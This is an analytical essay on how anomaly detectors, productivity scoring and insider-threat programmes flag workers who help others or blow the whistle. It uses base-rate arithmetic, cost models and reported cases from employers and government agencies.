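The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares the use of lie detectors in a criminal inquiry with their use in routine staff screening. It considers a test that catches half of all liars. If each suspect in the inquiry has a 50% chance of being guilty, a suspect who fails the test has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency tests all its employees, and one in 1,000 is lying about something serious, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance of being one of those liars. The Council found that the ratio of false positives to true positives depended much more on the base rate than on either the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold.

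An alert about a clerk is more likely to be correct if files have already gone missing from her office than if the software checks everyone routinely. It is also more likely to be correct when the behavior it targets is common. If a fifth of a warehouse's staff were idling, and a detector caught 80% of them and flagged 1% of everyone else, about 95% of its alerts would be correct. Rarity is mainly a problem for fraud and insider-threat systems, though productivity software can treat people unfairly for other reasons.

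By Bayes' rule, if the detection rate d equals the false-positive rate f, precision equals the base rate and an alert provides no information. Schneier's *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* quotes an account of an FBI attempt to predict which insiders would turn malicious. The system was statistically worse than random, so an alert from it should have made an employee slightly less suspect.

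### Adding the prosocial deviants

So far we have assumed that all innocent people are equally likely to trigger an alert. Axelsson noted that detection is really an "n-valued" problem, meaning there are many kinds of intrusion. There are also different kinds of innocent people, and we can account for them in Bayes' rule by giving each group its own base rate and flag rate.

A hypothetical workforce of 10,000 has 5 malicious employees, 200 prosocial deviants and 9,795 ordinary employees. "Ordinary" covers everyone else, including people whose conduct is unusual but harmless. At a loose threshold, the system flags 80% of malicious employees, 20% of prosocial deviants and 1% of ordinary employees. At a strict threshold, it flags 60%, 10% and 0.2% of these groups.

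| | People | Flagged at the loose threshold | Share of alerts | Flagged at the strict threshold | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 4 | 3% | 3 | 7% |
| Prosocial | 200 | 40 | 28% | 20 | 47% |
| Ordinary | 9,795 | 98 | 69% | 20 | 46% |
| Total | 10,000 | 142 | | 43 | |

The strict threshold is better by the usual measures. Precision more than doubles, the analyst has 99 fewer people to investigate, and 20 fewer prosocial deviants are flagged. But prosocial deviants now make up nearly half of the list. They are 20 times as likely as ordinary colleagues to be flagged at the loose threshold and 50 times as likely at the strict one. An employer who notices only the improved precision might start punishing people based on an alert, even though a larger share of those flagged are now the people it should least want to punish.

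This happens because prosocial deviants are in the sparse upper tail of the distribution. Most ordinary employees flagged at the loose threshold score just above it after an odd day or two, so a small increase in the threshold removes four fifths of them. The clerk who opened 140 files scores higher, so she is more likely to remain flagged. Bell curves of equal width give roughly the flag rates in the table when the threshold rises from 2.3 to 2.9 standard deviations. This assumes that prosocial deviants' scores centre 1.5 standard deviations above those of ordinary employees, and malicious employees' scores 3.2 above.

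The result doesn't depend on there being 200 prosocial deviants. With only 50, their share of the alerts would still double, from about 9% to 18%. It does depend on how their scores are distributed, and there are at least three situations in which a stricter threshold would not raise their share:

- Their conduct may leave no trace in the features. If the system flags them no more often than ordinary employees, they account for about 2% of alerts at either threshold.
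- Their scores may be only moderately high. There is a limit to how many files a clerk can correct in one evening, while a thief can copy the whole archive. In this example the prosocial share rises only if the strict threshold still flags more than about 4.4% of them.
- The threshold may already be very strict. On the bell curves above, the prosocial share peaks at a little over half and then falls, because the malicious scores extend furthest. By that point, however, the system is catching only about a third of the malicious employees.

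Nobody seems to have measured how often anomaly detectors flag prosocial deviants in a real workplace. The calculation is based on how detectors work, and it is useful because it shows that an employer would need to measure this rate.

### What each mistake costs

An employer has to set the threshold somewhere, and the usual way to choose is to weigh the losses. If a correct alert prevents the damage, the system should flag a person with score x only if

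P(malicious | x) × loss from a miss > P(prosocial | x) × loss from flagging a prosocial person + P(ordinary | x) × loss from flagging an ordinary person

Rare misconduct can still justify an alert under this rule, because a large loss can offset a small probability. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that, with two groups, the best decision rule depends only on the ratio of one group's base rate times cost to the other's. If one employee in 2,000 is malicious and a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false alert, the employer should set the threshold as if half the staff were malicious and both mistakes cost the same.

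The employer can also use the rule to compare the two thresholds in the table. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches one more malicious employee but also flags 20 more prosocial deviants and 78 more ordinary employees. Suppose an alert about an ordinary employee costs $500 in staff time and upset. If the employer assumes that an alert about a prosocial deviant costs the same, the extra alerts cost $49,000, and the loose threshold is worthwhile if missing a malicious employee costs more than that.

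But an alert about a prosocial deviant may cost much more if it discourages her and her colleagues from helping again. If such an alert costs $10,000, the extra alerts cost $239,000 in total. When a missed thief costs $100,000, counting this lost help will lead an employer to choose the strict threshold instead of the loose one. The National Research Council makes a similar point about security staff, noting that false accusations do more harm when the people accused are vital to national security.

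Standard software does not detect when a user leaves out a cost. scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes a tool that finds the cut-off with the lowest "business cost". In one of its examples, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. The user supplies these figures, so any cost left out has no effect on the cut-off.

The costs assigned to false alerts and undetected attacks can greatly change how many benign employees are flagged. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models an organisation that plants decoy files and other fake resources (honeypots) and flags anyone who interacts with them often enough. Its formula adds the damage an insider does before detection to the cost of falsely flagging benign employees. When a false alert costs ten times as much as each unit of time that an attack continues, the lowest-cost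 design falsely flags about 3% of benign employees. When the two costs are equal, it flags 25%, and when each unit of attack time costs ten times as much as a false alert, it flags 58%. Employees behave the same way in all three cases. The formula also assigns the same cost to every benign employee flagged, covering investigation, disruption and lost productivity, so it leaves out the extra loss from flagging someone who was helping.

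### Thresholds and quotas

Many organisations investigate as many of the highest scorers as their analysts have time for, rather than setting a threshold by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed cases. An analyst who reads the top 50 names each month and a company that flags the top 1% of its staff are both working to a quota.

In the invented workforce, a 1% quota flags 100 people. On the bell curves above, about 4 of them are malicious, 32 prosocial and 64 ordinary. If all five malicious employees resign, the quota still flags 100 people, about a third of them prosocial deviants. It also flags 100 if the whole workforce becomes more honest and more careful. A fixed threshold would raise fewer alerts as behaviour improved, but a quota always makes somebody look suspicious. If one person is permanently cleared, the next person in the ranking is flagged instead.

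A quota keeps the analyst's workload manageable when everybody's behaviour changes at once. Suppose a flood closes several branches and 600 employees work late, opening one another's files to keep payments going. A fixed threshold might flag all 600, while the quota flags only 100, although those 100 may be the employees who helped the most.

Thresholds set in standard deviations can behave like either system. Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) give cut-offs of two or three standard deviations, which cover about 95% and 99.7% of values on a bell curve. In a workforce of 10,000, about 500 people would fall outside the first cut-off and about 30 outside the second. The threshold is fixed if the employer calculates the mean and standard deviation once and keeps them. If the software recalculates them every month, the cut-off moves as conduct changes, and the software keeps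 flagging roughly the same share of people, provided the distribution of scores keeps its shape.

A quota is a reasonable way to decide whom to look at first when time is short, but it can't justify punishment, because being in the top 1% shows only that 99% of colleagues scored lower.

### When one miss is a catastrophe

The best argument for a low threshold is that some misses are so harmful that almost any number of false alerts is worth accepting. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes this argument about the body's defences, such as panic and fever. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and being attacked does as much harm as losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. At that cut-off, running is sensible even though 99 of every 100 escapes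 are unnecessary. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes a similar argument about fire alarms, most of which are false but cause little inconvenience.

A threshold that flags few people can also be dangerous. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than it believed polygraphs to be. A threshold that catches eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that fails only 39 loyal employees catches two spies and lets eight through. Passing the test at that second threshold reduces the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the Council found that officials widely believed someone who passed had been "cleared". It estimated that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, would probably have passed three such tests in 15 years of spying before he had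 done considerable damage.

A catastrophe can also follow when an institution notices a danger and does not act. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to notify the police about the alleged shooter, but OpenAI denies this. If the claims are true, a lower threshold for alerts would not have helped, because people inside the company had already recommended going to the police.

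Nesse's argument depends on the response to a false alarm doing little harm. Running from an imaginary lion uses 100 calories, and leaving a building for a false fire alarm takes ten minutes. A quick look at the rota after an alert does about as little harm, but a suspension does more, even if the employer later apologises. The National Research Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results who were in effect suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". The harm came partly from the number of false positives and partly from how the agency responded to them. An employer can therefore keep a low threshold for looking at someone and a much higher one for taking any action against her.

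### Staged checks

Medicine uses this approach in cancer screening. A cheap test flags most people who have the disease, along with many who don't, and a more accurate and more expensive test then separates them. The National Research Council recommended that if agencies screened staff with polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. But it noted that a low threshold at the first stage produces many expensive investigations, and that raising it to save money lets more spies through. The council knew of no second test more accurate than the polygraph that an agency could use before a full investigation.

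Some alerts about prosocial deviants may be easier to resolve, because a reviewer can find the explanation by asking a supervisor or checking an appointment book. The second check has to use sources like these rather than the log that triggered the alert.

In the invented workforce, suppose the second check keeps 90% of the malicious employees and clears 90% of both innocent groups. Of the 142 people flagged at the loose threshold, about 17 remain, of whom 21% are malicious and 23% prosocial. Now suppose the second check relies on the same features as the first, and clears 90% of the ordinary employees but only half of the prosocial deviants. About 33 people remain, 60% of them prosocial, and the employer has more confidence in this worse list because it has investigated everyone on it twice.

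### Waiting for another signal

An employer can also wait to see whether the unusual behaviour continues. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting as an answer to the base-rate problem, arguing that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It derives the optimal waiting time before acting, but because that policy is hard to apply, it also offers a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than policies often used in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which trigger action after a set number of signals.

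Mehrani and colleagues compare a system that flags an employee at the first interaction with a decoy file against systems that wait for two or three interactions. Each system uses the number of decoys and the monitoring period that minimize its total cost. When a false alert costs more than an attack, requiring two interactions typically cuts the total cost by 74%, and requiring three cuts it by 81% to 88%. When the two cost the same, the savings are 42% for two interactions and 55% to 60% for three. But when an attack costs ten times as much as a false alert, waiting typically raises the total cost by 9% to 14%, because the insider does damage in the meantime.

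That exception may matter less than it seems, because the model assumes a base rate of 20%, with exactly one malicious employee among five. With one in 2,000, as in the invented workforce, false alerts would have about 500 times as much weight in the formula. They would outweigh the attack even with the assumed losses that favoured acting immediately. The model's figures are illustrative, though, and no organisation has tested its conclusions on real employees.

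Waiting for repeated interactions also works only if benign employees are less likely than attackers to repeat them. When benign employees in the model often interact with decoys by accident, and attackers interact with them only slightly more often, a system that requires two interactions and must catch 99% of attackers still falsely flags 74% of benign employees. Mehrani and colleagues assume throughout that malicious employees interact with decoys at least as often as benign ones do.

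That assumption may be wrong for prosocial deviants. A policy of waiting for more alerts helps a clerk who corrects a colleague's dates once, but a pharmacist whose patients need an interpreter is unusual every day. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary pharmacist on any given day and a 20% chance of flagging her, and that the days are independent. If the manager acts after one alert in a five-day week, he will act against 4.9% of ordinary pharmacists each week and has a 67% chance of acting against her. If he waits for two alerts, those figures fall to 0.1% and 26%. Waiting cuts her risk by more than half, but it also increases her risk relative to an ordinary colleague's, from about 14 times as high to more than 250 times.

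## Productivity monitoring and time spent helping people

Idleness is far more common than theft, so software that detected it accurately would raise mostly correct alerts. But productivity software usually counts keystrokes, calls, scans, visits or minutes per client, and managers infer idleness from a low count. An alert that a social worker has not touched her keyboard for 40 minutes can be accurate even if she spent those minutes calming a frightened patient.

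Help given in person often leaves no digital trace, so monitoring software counts it as idle time. It can also record lengthy help as slow work. Suppose a social worker spends three hours of an eight-hour day writing notes, four with patients and one advising a colleague. Her keyboard is active for 38% of the day. If she halves her time with patients and writes longer notes instead, the figure rises to 63%. Comparing her with other social workers would partly solve the problem, because they all spend time away from their keyboards, but whoever spends the most time with patients would still tend to score lowest.

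### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer rewards only the part of a job that it can measure. In a simple version of their model, t₁ is the number of hours the social worker spends on measured work, such as typing notes, and t₂ is the number she spends on unmeasured work, such as sitting with patients. She receives a fixed wage, w, plus a bonus, α, for each measured hour:

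payoff = w + α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

C is the burden her total hours place on her. The model assumes she will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because some work is more pleasant than none. If α is zero, she has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so she will divide her time however the employer asks. If α is above zero, every hour she moves from patients to notes earns her α and leaves C unchanged, so she stops seeing patients. An employer that needs both kinds of work therefore does best by paying no bonus, even if it can measure the typing perfectly.

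Real people don't switch so completely, partly because they care about their patients. We can add this to the model by letting v be the value the social worker places on an hour with a patient. She then moves the hour to her notes only if α is greater than v. A small bonus doesn't change what she does, but a large one, or a threat to her job, may outweigh her concern. A colleague who cares more has a higher v, so she keeps seeing patients and accepts the worse score. The measure may therefore penalise the most committed people most.

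The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If monitoring makes the social worker stop reading the newspaper, her patients lose nothing. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a strong incentive for one doesn't reduce the time spent on the other. That is difficult when the same person has to sit with the patient and write the notes.

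### Time with patients and colleagues

*The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), describes a real case much like this one at UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer. Jessica Hornig supervised two dozen social workers and therapists there, whose patients had drug addictions and other serious problems. She said their laptops marked them idle when they stopped typing for more than a short while, including during sensitive conversations with patients and visits to drug treatment centres. Performance reviews rated social workers from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally engaged, and the ratings affected their pay. Hornig's team spent hours each week piecing together other records of their work. A spokesman for Optum, a division of the company, confirmed that it monitored employees but said it considered several factors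 in evaluations.

Helping colleagues can lower the score in the same way. beSpacific's excerpt from *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* includes another account from UnitedHealth, about a therapist named Megan Polney. She sometimes accrued idle time while discussing cases with colleagues, which affected her chances of bonuses and promotion.

Carol Kraemer, a finance executive at the software group ESW Capital, was paid only for the minutes in which tracking software detected active work. She oversaw more than a dozen people, and mentoring them often left no digital trace. She could claim offline work as "manual time" if someone approved it. Kraemer later sued Crossover, the firm that hired and managed ESW's workers, for unpaid wages, and the case was settled privately. Neither company replied to Kantor and Sundaram's questions.

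At Allina Health, a non-profit health system in Minnesota, hospice chaplains had to earn "productivity points". From August 2020, they entered a forecast in a spreadsheet each morning, and software calculated each evening whether they had met their goals. A visit to a dying patient earned as little as one point, a funeral 1.75 and a phone call to grieving relatives 0.25, so seven calls counted as much as one funeral. Chaplains could earn points more easily in group settings such as nursing homes than by visiting patients in separate homes around the city.

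This system counted time with patients, but crudely. Heather Thonvold, one of the chaplains, described having to choose between patients who earned points and patients who needed a visit. Thonvold admitted to occasional "spiritual care drive-bys", which meant looking in on a sleeping patient, asking the nurse about any concerns, and counting it as a visit. Some chaplains gave up points to stay with patients and risked a reprimand. Thonvold and another chaplain, Margo Richardson, eventually quit because they felt the metrics kept them from doing their work properly.

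Allina's director of hospice called the project a success. She said it had made goals more transparent and balanced workloads better, and that patient satisfaction and staff engagement scores had risen. These outcomes are better evidence than a rise in points would be, but average satisfaction can rise even if the few patients who need the longest visits get less time.

The earlier example of the pharmacist with interpreted appointments closely resembles a real case. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Lannie Duong adjusted medicines for clinic patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through interpreters. Duong said that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, and that managers asked in her performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient.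 She went on medical leave, began volunteering to organise a union, and says that her employment was terminated after the leave. The story doesn't name the employer or include its side. Duong's account is evidence that managers questioned her about long appointments, but it doesn't establish that the appointments led to her losing the job, or how much of their length was due to interpreting.

### Warehouse workers and postal workers

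Amazon used to measure warehouse workers' "time off task", the time they spent not doing their assigned work. Its *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, written for the JFK8 warehouse in New York, told managers to count every gap of at least five minutes. A first day with 30 to 59 minutes off task led to a written warning, and a day with 60 to 119 minutes to a final one. Two hours off task in a day, or a third day within a year with at least 30 minutes, led to dismissal.

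Under these rules, a worker who left her station six times, for five minutes each time, to help new colleagues would reach the 30 minutes needed for a warning. If she made ten four-minute trips instead, she would be away for 40 minutes but accumulate no time off task. The template for written warnings included the sentence "Your customers and teammates count on you to remain on task."

The guidelines also set a quota by requiring managers to identify the "top offender" in their team on each shift and hold a "seek to understand" conversation with them. If the worker had a good explanation, such as a fault in the tracking, the manager could move on to the next person in the ranking. Some workers could appeal to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow employees, but temporary agency staff could not. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI-related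 harms, says the example records listed "talking to another Amazon associate" as an infraction. That could mean gossiping or showing someone how to use a machine.

According to Kantor and Sundaram, an Amazon spokeswoman said in 2022 that the company had since retired the term "time off task" and told managers to look only into idle periods longer than 15 minutes. She explained that employees might need to confer with a colleague or spend a few extra minutes in the toilet. Amazon itself thus acknowledged that the old threshold could flag ordinary cooperation.

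In Britain, Royal Mail's delivery scanners record where postal workers stand still. The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) contains sworn testimony about the system from the company's chief executive, Simon Thompson. Managers see the stops the next day as yellow dots on a map, with larger dots for longer stops. Thompson said the company used the data to balance workloads, under a 2018 agreement with the Communication Workers Union, and that nobody could use it for performance management.

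The committee showed Thompson a chart from one delivery office that compared individual workers' stop times, and a whiteboard from another that read "don't get caught" beside a list of workers and their delivery speeds. He called both breaches of policy. He said that only 16 conduct cases had referred to the data in the previous three months, out of 3.6 million delivery rounds, but that figure omits informal warnings. The committee had received more than 1,000 emails, mostly from postal workers. Post & Parcel's *Royal Mail has systemically failed to deliver* prints excerpts from the committee's report, which concluded that managers had used the data both in disciplinary cases and to dissuade staff from stopping on their rounds.

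Royal Mail also seems to expect its staff to stop when someone needs help. The Independent says the company reportedly sacked a postman who told a 72-year-old woman lying on an icy doorstep that he was too "knackered" to help her up. If he had spent ten minutes looking after her, the map might have shown the stop as a large yellow dot.

The US Postal Service also monitors idle time while encouraging carriers to help people. USPS's *Reconnect local* (2022) praises Peter Sigona, a carrier who stopped to help a woman recovering from a stroke. Her phone was out of order, which also disabled her medical alert device. Sigona called her cousin and later came back to tell her that a repair worker was on the way. But according to Government Executive's *‘They don’t care about my life’* (2023), managers receive an alert when a carrier is idle for more than ten minutes, and this can affect the carrier's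 performance rating. Scientific American's *Postal Service Ignoring Heat Risks to Mail Carriers, Investigation Finds* describes a presentation that cited 98,521 hours of "inactive delivery time" and told managers to monitor carriers through their scanners.

The carriers' union, NALC (2023), reported that managers in some areas were disciplining carriers for "stationary events". It listed many innocent reasons for a scanner to stand still, including a large bank of mailboxes, a fuel stop, a lunch break, a rest in the heat and a poor signal. In the best-known case, WFAA reports that a manager in Dallas disciplined Eugene Gates Jr. for a stationary event in May 2023, weeks before he collapsed on his route in the summer heat and died. His case concerns rest rather than helping a customer. No published case seems to show a manager disciplining a carrier for a stop like Sigona's, although the scanner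 would record it the same way.

### Home-care workers who take clients out

In 2016 the US Congress required states to electronically verify home-care visits paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021), the system must record the service, who provided and received it, the date, the location, and the start and end times. The law doesn't require satellite tracking, but some states use it.

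A worker who meets a disabled client at a clinic, or finishes her shift with him at a supermarket, is helping him live outside his home. OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* says that some states flag every location outside the home as non-compliant, while others let people register places in advance. According to *Spring 2026 EVV Compliance Recording 2.0* (2026), a training presentation from the software supplier HHAeXchange, a visit in Minnesota is non-compliant if the worker uses the mobile app to clock in or out too far from an expected location. This is a design choice, as HHAeXchange's guide to its app describes a version that simply labels any location more than 200 feet from the client's home "Community".

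Some of the 12 clients and eight workers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed in Ohio, Illinois and Texas said login requirements kept workers from helping with urgent needs at the start of a shift, such as getting to the toilet. A worker could help the client first and correct the time afterwards, but in Minnesota a manual correction makes the visit non-compliant.

Most of these checks are fixed rules, but regulators want to add anomaly detection. Slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) quote federal advice that Maine investigate care providers with unusually many manually entered or adjusted visits, and search the visit data for outliers. Such a search could flag providers that bill for invented visits, but also providers whose clients often need urgent help or go out a lot, since their workers would have more visits to correct.

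In *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu drew on interviews with twenty workers and clients, as well as advocates and activists, and found that the monitoring had a chilling effect on disabled and older people's daily lives. In a later article, *Working against the Clock* (2024), she adds that the monitoring limits where clients go. OnLabor cites a 2020 survey in which clients said they left home less often for fear of breaking the location rules. Small interview studies like Mateescu's can show how a rule obstructs care, but not how many visits it affects.

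### How strong the evidence is

The clearest cases of workers being penalised for helping people, at UnitedHealth, Allina and Duong's clinic, come mainly from current or former workers. Their accounts are specific and resemble one another, though people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. Amazon's guidelines and Royal Mail's sworn testimony are stronger evidence of how employers monitored people, but neither shows that anyone was penalised for helping someone.

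Most of the tools simply count activity, so the cases are only indirect evidence about software that learns a baseline. But software that learned only from keystrokes would also have no record of the conversation with the patient.

In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*. Weeks earlier, the state's governor had signed five laws on AI at work, by the count in KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026). According to Lansing's *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (2026), the report names dozens of monitoring products and includes first-hand accounts from 25 workers in industries such as healthcare, warehousing, software, cleaning and hospitality. It concludes that such tools are widespread, especially those that collect biometric data such as fingerprints or facial features.

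The report mainly adds breadth, since the earlier cases come from only a few employers. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations in the coalition, told Lansing that some workers in the report lost their jobs and couldn't contest the decision because they couldn't find out whom to speak to. That matters for someone whose explanation is missing from the data, but Sánchez did not say that those workers had been helping anyone. Accounts from 25 people also can't establish how common the tools are, and the OECD's survey of managers is better evidence of that. The coalition also campaigns for tighter rules, including rights for workers to appeal and to see and correct their data, so it had a reason to look for harmful cases.

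Nobody seems to have published the share of productivity alerts that involve workers helping people, but some employers may already hold part of the data. Amazon's guidelines required managers to record the explanations workers gave in "seek to understand" conversations, and Royal Mail says its managers sometimes ask about long stops. However, workers will mention helping someone only if they think it counts as an excuse.

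### The employers' case for measurement

Without measurements, a manager has to rely on impressions, which may favour friends, confident talkers and people who stay late without doing much. Marisa Goldenberg, who ran a division of the company Kraemer joined, told Kantor and Sundaram that tracking was "a way to really just focus on the results". Former supervisors there said the software had exposed people who played video games, used bots to imitate typing or secretly passed their work to cheaper subcontractors. Colleagues may have had to make up for the work these people did not do.

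Measurement can also show that someone has too much to do. Royal Mail's operations development director, Ricky McAulay, told the committee that the scanner data helped identify routes that took longer than scheduled, so that managers could take some work off them. Without such data, managers may give the heaviest route to whoever complains least. Allina told its chaplains that it was introducing stricter procedures because their workloads varied too widely.

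The argument for monitoring is strongest where the person who needs help can't report neglect. Some people interviewed by Miller and colleagues said that electronic verification encouraged workers to arrive on time, which mattered most for older clients with cognitive limitations. When it worked properly, it also produced more accurate records than paper timesheets. Federal investigators opened more than 200 cases of fraud and of patient harm or neglect in personal care between late 2012 and 2016. But the Congressional Budget Office expected savings of only $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people affected.

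Holmström and Milgrom object to rewarding a partial measure, not to collecting one, so an employer can still use a count if it doesn't affect pay or discipline. Royal Mail's agreement with the union was meant to set such limits, but the company's leaders described them differently. Thompson told the committee that the data could not be used in performance management, while Keith Williams, the chairman of Royal Mail's parent company, remembered agreeing only that it would not be the sole evidence in a disciplinary case. Managers in at least one delivery office had put their workers' stop times on the wall.

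## Insider-threat programmes, dedicated staff and whistleblowers

Unlike productivity software, which penalises people for doing too little, insider-threat programmes often flag them for doing too much. A social worker whose productivity score fell because she spent the afternoon with patients might stay until nine to finish her notes, and an insider-threat programme could then flag her late login.

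The American government runs the best-documented programmes. In October 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning passed classified documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

### How a programme combines its evidence

According to the Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), national policy requires an agency to monitor what people do on classified networks, evaluate personnel security records, train employees to report what they notice, and gather all of this for analysis in a central office, which officials call the hub.

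Suppose the clerk who corrected her colleague's dates works for such an agency. The access log shows that she opened 140 files at nine in the evening. Her personnel record shows a recent quarrel with her manager, and a colleague reports that she has been asking about other people's caseloads. An analyst at the hub considers all three together and decides whether to close the matter or refer it to investigators, the personnel office, a staff support service or her supervisor.

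*Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out*, a government guide for employers from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, advises that one anomaly may not stand out, but that anomalies in several areas may indicate a threat. This is good advice if the anomalies are independent, but the clerk's three have the same cause. She found the wrong dates, asked around, and argued with the manager who ignored her, so an analyst who treats these as separate signs is counting one event three times.

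The personnel indicators in an insider-threat programme can be very broad. The Marine Corps' *Insider Threat*, a list of Defense Department indicators, includes debts, foreign relatives, psychiatric conditions and "ill-will" towards the employer. It also includes "Human Resources (HR) complaints" without specifying whether the employee made the complaint or was the subject of it. The entry comes between reprimands and demotions, which suggests complaints against the employee, but a hub that counts all HR complaints would include both kinds. In 2010 the government's counterintelligence office asked agencies whether they used "despondence and grumpiness" to judge whether someone was becoming less trustworthy, according to the 2014 news article *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

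### Indicators and the helpful conduct that matches them

Several agencies publish lists of suspicious behaviour for managers and colleagues. The FBI's *The Insider Threat* is a brochure for companies, and the Defense Security Service's *Insider Threats* is one for defence contractors. *Insider threat* (Zallas, 2013) gives a similar list to staff at an American air force base. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of helpful conduct that would leave the same trace.

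| Indicator | Source | Helpful conduct with the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| "notable enthusiasm for overtime work" | FBI | Covering for a colleague on sick leave |
| "Repeated or un-required work outside of normal duty hours" | Defense Security Service | Fixing an error before it reaches the public in the morning |
| "Accessing DoD systems and applications at off-hours" | Marine Corps | Answering an urgent request from a unit in another time zone |
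| "Interest in matters outside the scope of their duties" | FBI | Learning another team's work so that somebody can replace its only expert |
| "Printing an abnormally high volume of documents" | Zallas | Collecting evidence of wrongdoing before someone alters it |

The brochures do qualify some of these indicators. The FBI's entry on overtime concerns hours "when clandestine activities could be more easily conducted", and Zallas lists overtime that is "repeated, unusual or unnecessary". But conscientious employees also catch up on work when the office is empty. The FBI also lists a desire to help the "underdog" among the personal motives for spying, and many people who go into nursing or social work presumably share that desire.

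The Defense Security Service supports its list by noting that most people involved in espionage were later found to have shown at least one of the indicators. But spies are so rare that most people who show an indicator will be loyal. The agency nonetheless tells readers of its brochure that it is better to report "overzealously" than never to report. Such reporting does almost no harm to the person who makes the report, but it harms the colleague reported for staying late.

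### Preparing a lawful disclosure

Whistleblowers match the lists more closely than other helpful staff do. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a defence agency suspects that a contractor has falsified safety tests. Her own team's files don't show what the agency paid for, so she searches another team's. She copies the test results in case somebody changes them, and does it in the evening because her manager approved the contract. Then she contacts a lawyer and the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can lawfully receive such reports.

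Someone planning to leak the same files to a newspaper or sell them to a rival might take all of these steps except the last. The difference is who receives the files, and the hub may see the searching and copying weeks before anyone receives them. Agencies have good reason to look for leaks, since disclosing classified information can be a crime. FBI training slides (2014) list leaks to the media and bloggers alongside espionage and sabotage.

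The same slides list several kinds of "high risk" user, including people whose managers have told them they are underperforming, and people who face discipline or might lose their jobs. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a report from Congress's audit office, notes that employers sometimes demote, reassign or fire whistleblowers in retaliation. A manager who gives the engineer a bad appraisal for bringing up the safety tests therefore also gives the hub a reason to watch her.

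Requiring several indicators before acting doesn't fix this, and it can make whistleblowers a larger share of the suspects. Suppose an agency has 80,000 employees, of whom 40 are thieves and 160 are whistleblowers preparing lawful disclosures. Each of three indicators (searching outside one's role, copying in bulk and working at odd hours) applies to half the thieves, half the whistleblowers and 5% of everyone else. For simplicity, assume the indicators are independent within each of these three groups.

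| | People | Show one particular indicator | Show all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Preparing a disclosure | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 79,800 | 3,990 | 10 |
| Total | 80,000 | 4,090 | 35 |

In this invented example, waiting for all three indicators cuts the list from 4,090 people to 35. The share of thieves rises from 0.5% to 14%, and the share of whistleblowers from 2% to 57%. Both lists contain four whistleblowers for every thief because none of the indicators separates the two groups. If there were only 40 whistleblowers, they would make up a quarter of the final list.

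### Senator Grassley's dispute with the FBI

In December 2013 Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the FBI for its insider-threat training materials to check whether they protected whistleblowers. The FBI sent two training films and later offered a briefing, which took place on 4 April 2014 and went badly.

Grassley gave his staff's account in a Senate speech, which emptywheel's *Chuck Grassley* quotes at length. He said the head of the FBI's programme had told his staff not to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and officials would then know to avoid them. When the staff asked about this, he said, the officials walked out about ten minutes into the meeting. In an internal log (2014), the FBI blames the staff, saying they had requested a briefing on the insider-threat programme and then "badgered" the officials about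 whistleblowing. The released log is partly redacted and doesn't mention registration, but it records an official saying that, as far as he knew, any insider-threat investigation of a whistleblower is suspended.

Grassley said that registering whistleblowers would "clearly put a target on their backs". An FBI spokesman later told reporters that the bureau did not plan to register them and that there had been a misunderstanding about the nature of the briefing.

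The two versions differ less than they seem to. The programme can suspend an investigation on the grounds that the subject is a whistleblower only if someone in the programme knows she is one. An employee who wants to stay anonymous would have to give up her anonymity to benefit from the rule. The FBI would also have to check her claim, since a thief could call himself a whistleblower to stop an investigation.

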